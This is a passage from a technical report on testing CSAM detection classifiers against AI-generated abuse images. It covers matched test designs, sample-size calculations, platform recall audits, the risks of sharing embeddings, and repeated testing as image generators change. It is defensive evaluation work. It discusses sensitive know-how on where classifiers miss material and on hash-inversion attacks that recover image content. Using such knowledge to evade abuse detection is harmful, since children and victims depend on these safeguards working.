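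A statistician who has never seen the images can check the calculations from the scores and labels. Ideally, a second custodian would run the same model on its own collection to test whether the result depends on one archive.

Both sides also need to agree how much to publish. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that publishing a weakness in a safety tool can help offenders, and that established bodies coordinate the disclosure of software flaws but none does this for AI misuse. The custodian could publish the overall recall gap and its uncertainty, and give the detailed results only to the developer and organisations that use the classifier.

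### Matching photographs with generated images

The main comparison should match photographs and generated images on age band, severity and type of scene. For each combination, the custodian randomly selects as many photographs as there are generated images. The difference in recall estimates the appearance effect. Comparing the generated images with a second, unmatched sample of photographs gives the overall gap, and subtracting the appearance effect from this gap gives the composition effect.

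Finer categories make the match closer but harder to achieve. Five age bands, three severity categories and four types of scene give 60 combinations, so 680 generated images would leave an average of about 11 in each. Some combinations would contain generated images but no photographs. The custodian should report recall on those images separately instead of pairing them with photographs that show something else. As a rule, the custodian can't lawfully generate images to fill gaps.

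Testers should separate results for generated images by when each image was first found and by whether it is wholly generated or an altered photograph. Hotlines often don't know which generator made an image, but they know when they first found it. That date is only a rough guide to which generator made it, because people can share old images again or keep using an old generator.

The test also needs harmless photographs and harmless generated images, such as family pictures, beach scenes and lawful adult nudity. Most of these can come from outside the custodian. Hotlines can add reported images that turned out to be legal, which are especially hard to classify. According to Ofcom, the National Crime Agency wanted test sets to have a stated ratio of harmless to illegal images, while Ofcom thought a realistic set would be mostly harmless. The ratio matters little if the custodian reports recall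 and the false-positive rate separately.

Removing images that overlap with the training data takes more work. The developer gives the custodian hashes of its training images, and the custodian removes matching files and near copies from the test. The custodian then removes every other image from the same series or of the same victim. These removals must include generated images of known victims, whom hotline analysts can sometimes recognise.

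Excluding all known victims would make the generated images less typical of what hotlines find. The custodian should therefore base the main comparison on unfamiliar children and report recall on generated images of known victims separately.

A classifier may also learn the quirks of a collection. To guard against this, in one version of their test with adult and harmless material, Suriyakumar and colleagues withheld whole datasets from training. A custodian could do something similar by testing on photographs from a police force whose archive the developer had never used. Recent photographs from a solved case would be particularly useful, because investigators may be able to prove that a camera took them and they are too new to be in an older training set.

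### How many images the test needs

The required number of images depends mostly on the size of the gap that the test should be able to detect. If recall is $p_1$ on photographs and $p_2$ on generated images, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent images. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a gap that does not exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that does, which statisticians call 80% power.

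Distinguishing a recall of 0.90 from 0.85 takes about 680 photographs and 680 generated images. Distinguishing 0.90 from 0.80 takes about 200 of each, and 0.90 from 0.70 about 60 of each. Photographs are usually easier to find than generated images, so the custodian could use four photographs for each generated image. This would reduce the number of generated images needed to detect the five-point gap from 680 to about 470.

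Comparing false-positive rates requires larger groups because the rates are so low. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.3% takes about 7,800 harmless photographs and as many harmless generated images, all of which anyone can collect lawfully.

These figures assume that every image provides separate evidence. But a classifier that misses one image in a series will probably miss others. If there are $m$ images in each series and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, the number of images must rise by a factor of

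$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With 10 images per series and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so each group needs about 2,500 images instead of 680. The table shows the effect of other series sizes at the same correlation.

| Images used per series | Factor | Images needed per group | Series needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 680 | 680 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 880 | 440 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 2,500 | 250 |
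| 50 | 15.7 | 10,700 | 210 |

Adding more images from the same series soon stops helping. Even with thousands of images from each, the test would need about 200 different series. A custodian with plenty of series should take one or two images from each, which also reduces the labelling. If it has only 250 series, it needs about 10 images from each.

A group of 2,500 images would be more than half of the AI-generated still images that the IWF assessed in 2025, and the custodian might not have that many left after removing near copies and images of known victims. Combining images from two years or two hotlines would help if the hotlines removed duplicates and used the same labelling rules.

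Results broken down by period and type would be less precise. Four periods and two types of generated image make eight groups. With 200 independent images in each, the test could detect a ten-point gap in any one group but would often miss a five-point gap. Even if there were no real gaps, eight independent comparisons at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time. The registered plan should therefore name one main comparison and treat the others as leads to check in the next test.

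### Auditing a platform

A custodian's collection contains only images that somebody found, whereas a platform can check its classifier on the images people upload. Many platforms already have staff review flagged images, but those reviews measure precision, not recall, because nobody looks at the images the classifier did not flag.

Imagine that a classifier processes 1,000,000 images and flags 1,000, of which reviewers confirm 600 as CSAM. Its precision is 60%. To estimate recall, reviewers also examine a random 10,000 of the 999,000 unflagged images and find one that is CSAM. Each image in the sample represents about 100 unflagged ones, so the classifier missed about 100 abuse images, and its recall is about

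$$\frac{600}{600+100}\approx 0.86.$$

This estimate is based on a single missed image. The 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 3 to 560, which corresponds to a recall between 0.52 and nearly 1. If the sample had contained no CSAM, the estimated recall would have been 100%.

Reviewers can estimate the number of misses more precisely by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. Suppose 95 of the 100 missed images are among the 9,000 highest-scoring unflagged images and 5 are among the other 990,000. If reviewers examine 2,000 images from the first group and 8,000 from the second, they would expect to find about 21 misses in the first group, each representing 4.5 missed images, and probably none in the second. The typical error (standard error) in the estimated number of misses falls from about 100 to about 31 for the same number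 of images reviewed. Reviewers also have about 21 missed images to learn from instead of one.

But the heavier sampling provides little information about images with very low scores. Even if auditors checked 8,000 of them and found no CSAM, the 990,000 could still contain as many as about 370 abuse images, at 95% confidence. If the classifier scored some type of generated abuse image near zero, the audit would probably miss it. A second signal, such as user reports or another developer's classifier, could identify low-scoring images that deserve a closer look. Auditors must record each image's chance of selection so that they can correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

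CSAM is far more common in this example than it would be on most platforms. If 1 image in 100,000 were CSAM, a million uploads would contain 10, and a classifier with the same recall would miss one or two. A random sample of 10,000 uploads would have only about a 1% chance of including one that it missed. The platform would also need a lawful reason to let staff look at 10,000 people's images, nearly all of them harmless.

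Even a precise audit would measure recall on the platform's whole mix of images. If 5% of the 700 abuse images in the example were AI-generated, there would be only about 35 of them, too few to detect a difference in recall between generated images and photographs unless it was very large.

Platforms that keep hashes and classifier scores for past uploads could run a test that takes less work. When a hotline lists a newly assessed image, the platform would search its records for earlier uploads of that image and check whether its classifier had flagged them. If the hotline also supplied provenance labels, the platform could compare recall on photographs and generated images. It should exclude images that reached the hotline because the same classifier flagged them, because including them would inflate recall. The result would cover only images that a hotline eventually found.

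Platform audits can complement a custodian's test, because a classifier may behave differently on a particular service than it did in the test. X asked Ofcom for continuous evaluation on X's own platform. Ofcom replied that it does not know where a tool will run when it accredits the tool, but may consider separate compatibility tests before requiring a platform to use it.

### Sharing scores or embeddings

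If the custodian releases only totals, the analyst can answer only the questions that the two sides thought of in advance. Releasing each image's score with its labels would let the analyst examine other questions, but combinations of labels might identify a case. The custodian should therefore use broad categories for the labels, or run the analyst's code itself and release the results.

Embeddings are the lists of features that a network computes from each image. With embeddings and labels, a developer could retrain the classifier's final layer, look for clusters of missed images and check whether photographs and generated images occupy different regions of the embedding space. It could not use them to test a different network, because each network computes its own features. It also could not use them to correct a fault in the earlier layers, which may already have discarded the necessary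 information.

Embeddings might also reveal the images themselves. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) uses pictures from a public collection to examine attacks that recover image content from perceptual hashes. The researchers told NCMEC that their results contradicted its public assurances about the privacy of submitted hashes. A typical embedding contains more numbers than a perceptual hash, so a custodian shouldn't assume embeddings are safer. How much of an image someone could reconstruct depends on the network, and a custodian could measure this on lawful photographs before deciding what to release.

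The legal position is unsettled. Mai and colleagues note that US guidance, like the UK rule, covers data that can be converted into an image. This clearly includes a compressed file, which stores one exact picture. They find the rule much harder to apply to an image generator's weights, and think the answer may depend on whether a specific image can be recovered. One study they cite examined 350,000 of the most duplicated training images and found only 109 near copies.

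An embedding falls between these cases. Like a compressed file, it comes from one image, but it leaves out much of the detail. A reconstruction might show a recognisable child without reproducing the original, and it is unclear under the guidance that Mai and colleagues discuss whether that would count as conversion.

US practice may be somewhat more permissive. Kale and colleagues write that AI companies may sometimes be allowed to extract embeddings from CSAM found on their own platforms to train detection tools. Such permission would not necessarily let a hotline send embeddings to an outside developer.

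A safer arrangement keeps the embeddings with the custodian. The developer sends a program that retrains the final layer, the custodian runs it, and only the new weights leave. For a network with 1,000 features, that is about 1,000 numbers for the whole collection, whereas sharing the embeddings would release 1,000 for every image. The custodian should still check the weights before releasing them, because a layer trained on very few images could reveal something about each of them.

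### Repeating the test as generators change

A recall figure for generated images soon goes out of date, because it reflects the generators in use when the custodian collected the images. PUBLIC's study discusses a proposal for four-year accreditation, and suggests that a major software update could require a new assessment sooner. But recall can also fall when the software hasn't changed, so classifiers need regular retesting as well. PUBLIC found that the test images would also need updating over time.

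Testing every six months would match how hotlines already count their material. Each round should include a fixed set of older images and a new set from the previous six months. The results below are invented, for a case where the custodian has given every set the same mix of ages, severities and scenes.

| Classifier version | Recall on photographs | Recall on generated images from 2024 | Recall on generated images from early 2026 |
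|---|---|---|---|
| Released in 2024 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Released in 2026 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The first row shows that the old version's recall is eight points lower on images from early 2026 than on those from 2024. The last column shows that the update raised recall on the newer images by ten points. A developer that tested only the new version, and only on the newer images, would report recall of 0.86. Comparing that with the old version's 0.84 on the 2024 images would show a gain of two points, which would hide both the decline and most of the update's benefit.

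Repeated tests also give developers more chances of a lucky result. If 20 versions of a classifier each had a true recall of 0.85 and their errors were unrelated, the best result on 680 independent images would average nearly 0.88. Versions of the same classifier usually make similar errors, so the effect would be smaller in practice. But a developer could also adjust its model after each round until it did well on the fixed images. The custodian should limit the number of submissions, publish every registered result and hold back some images for occasional checks. If recall rises on the fixed set but not on the images held back, the developer has probably fitted its classifier to the test.
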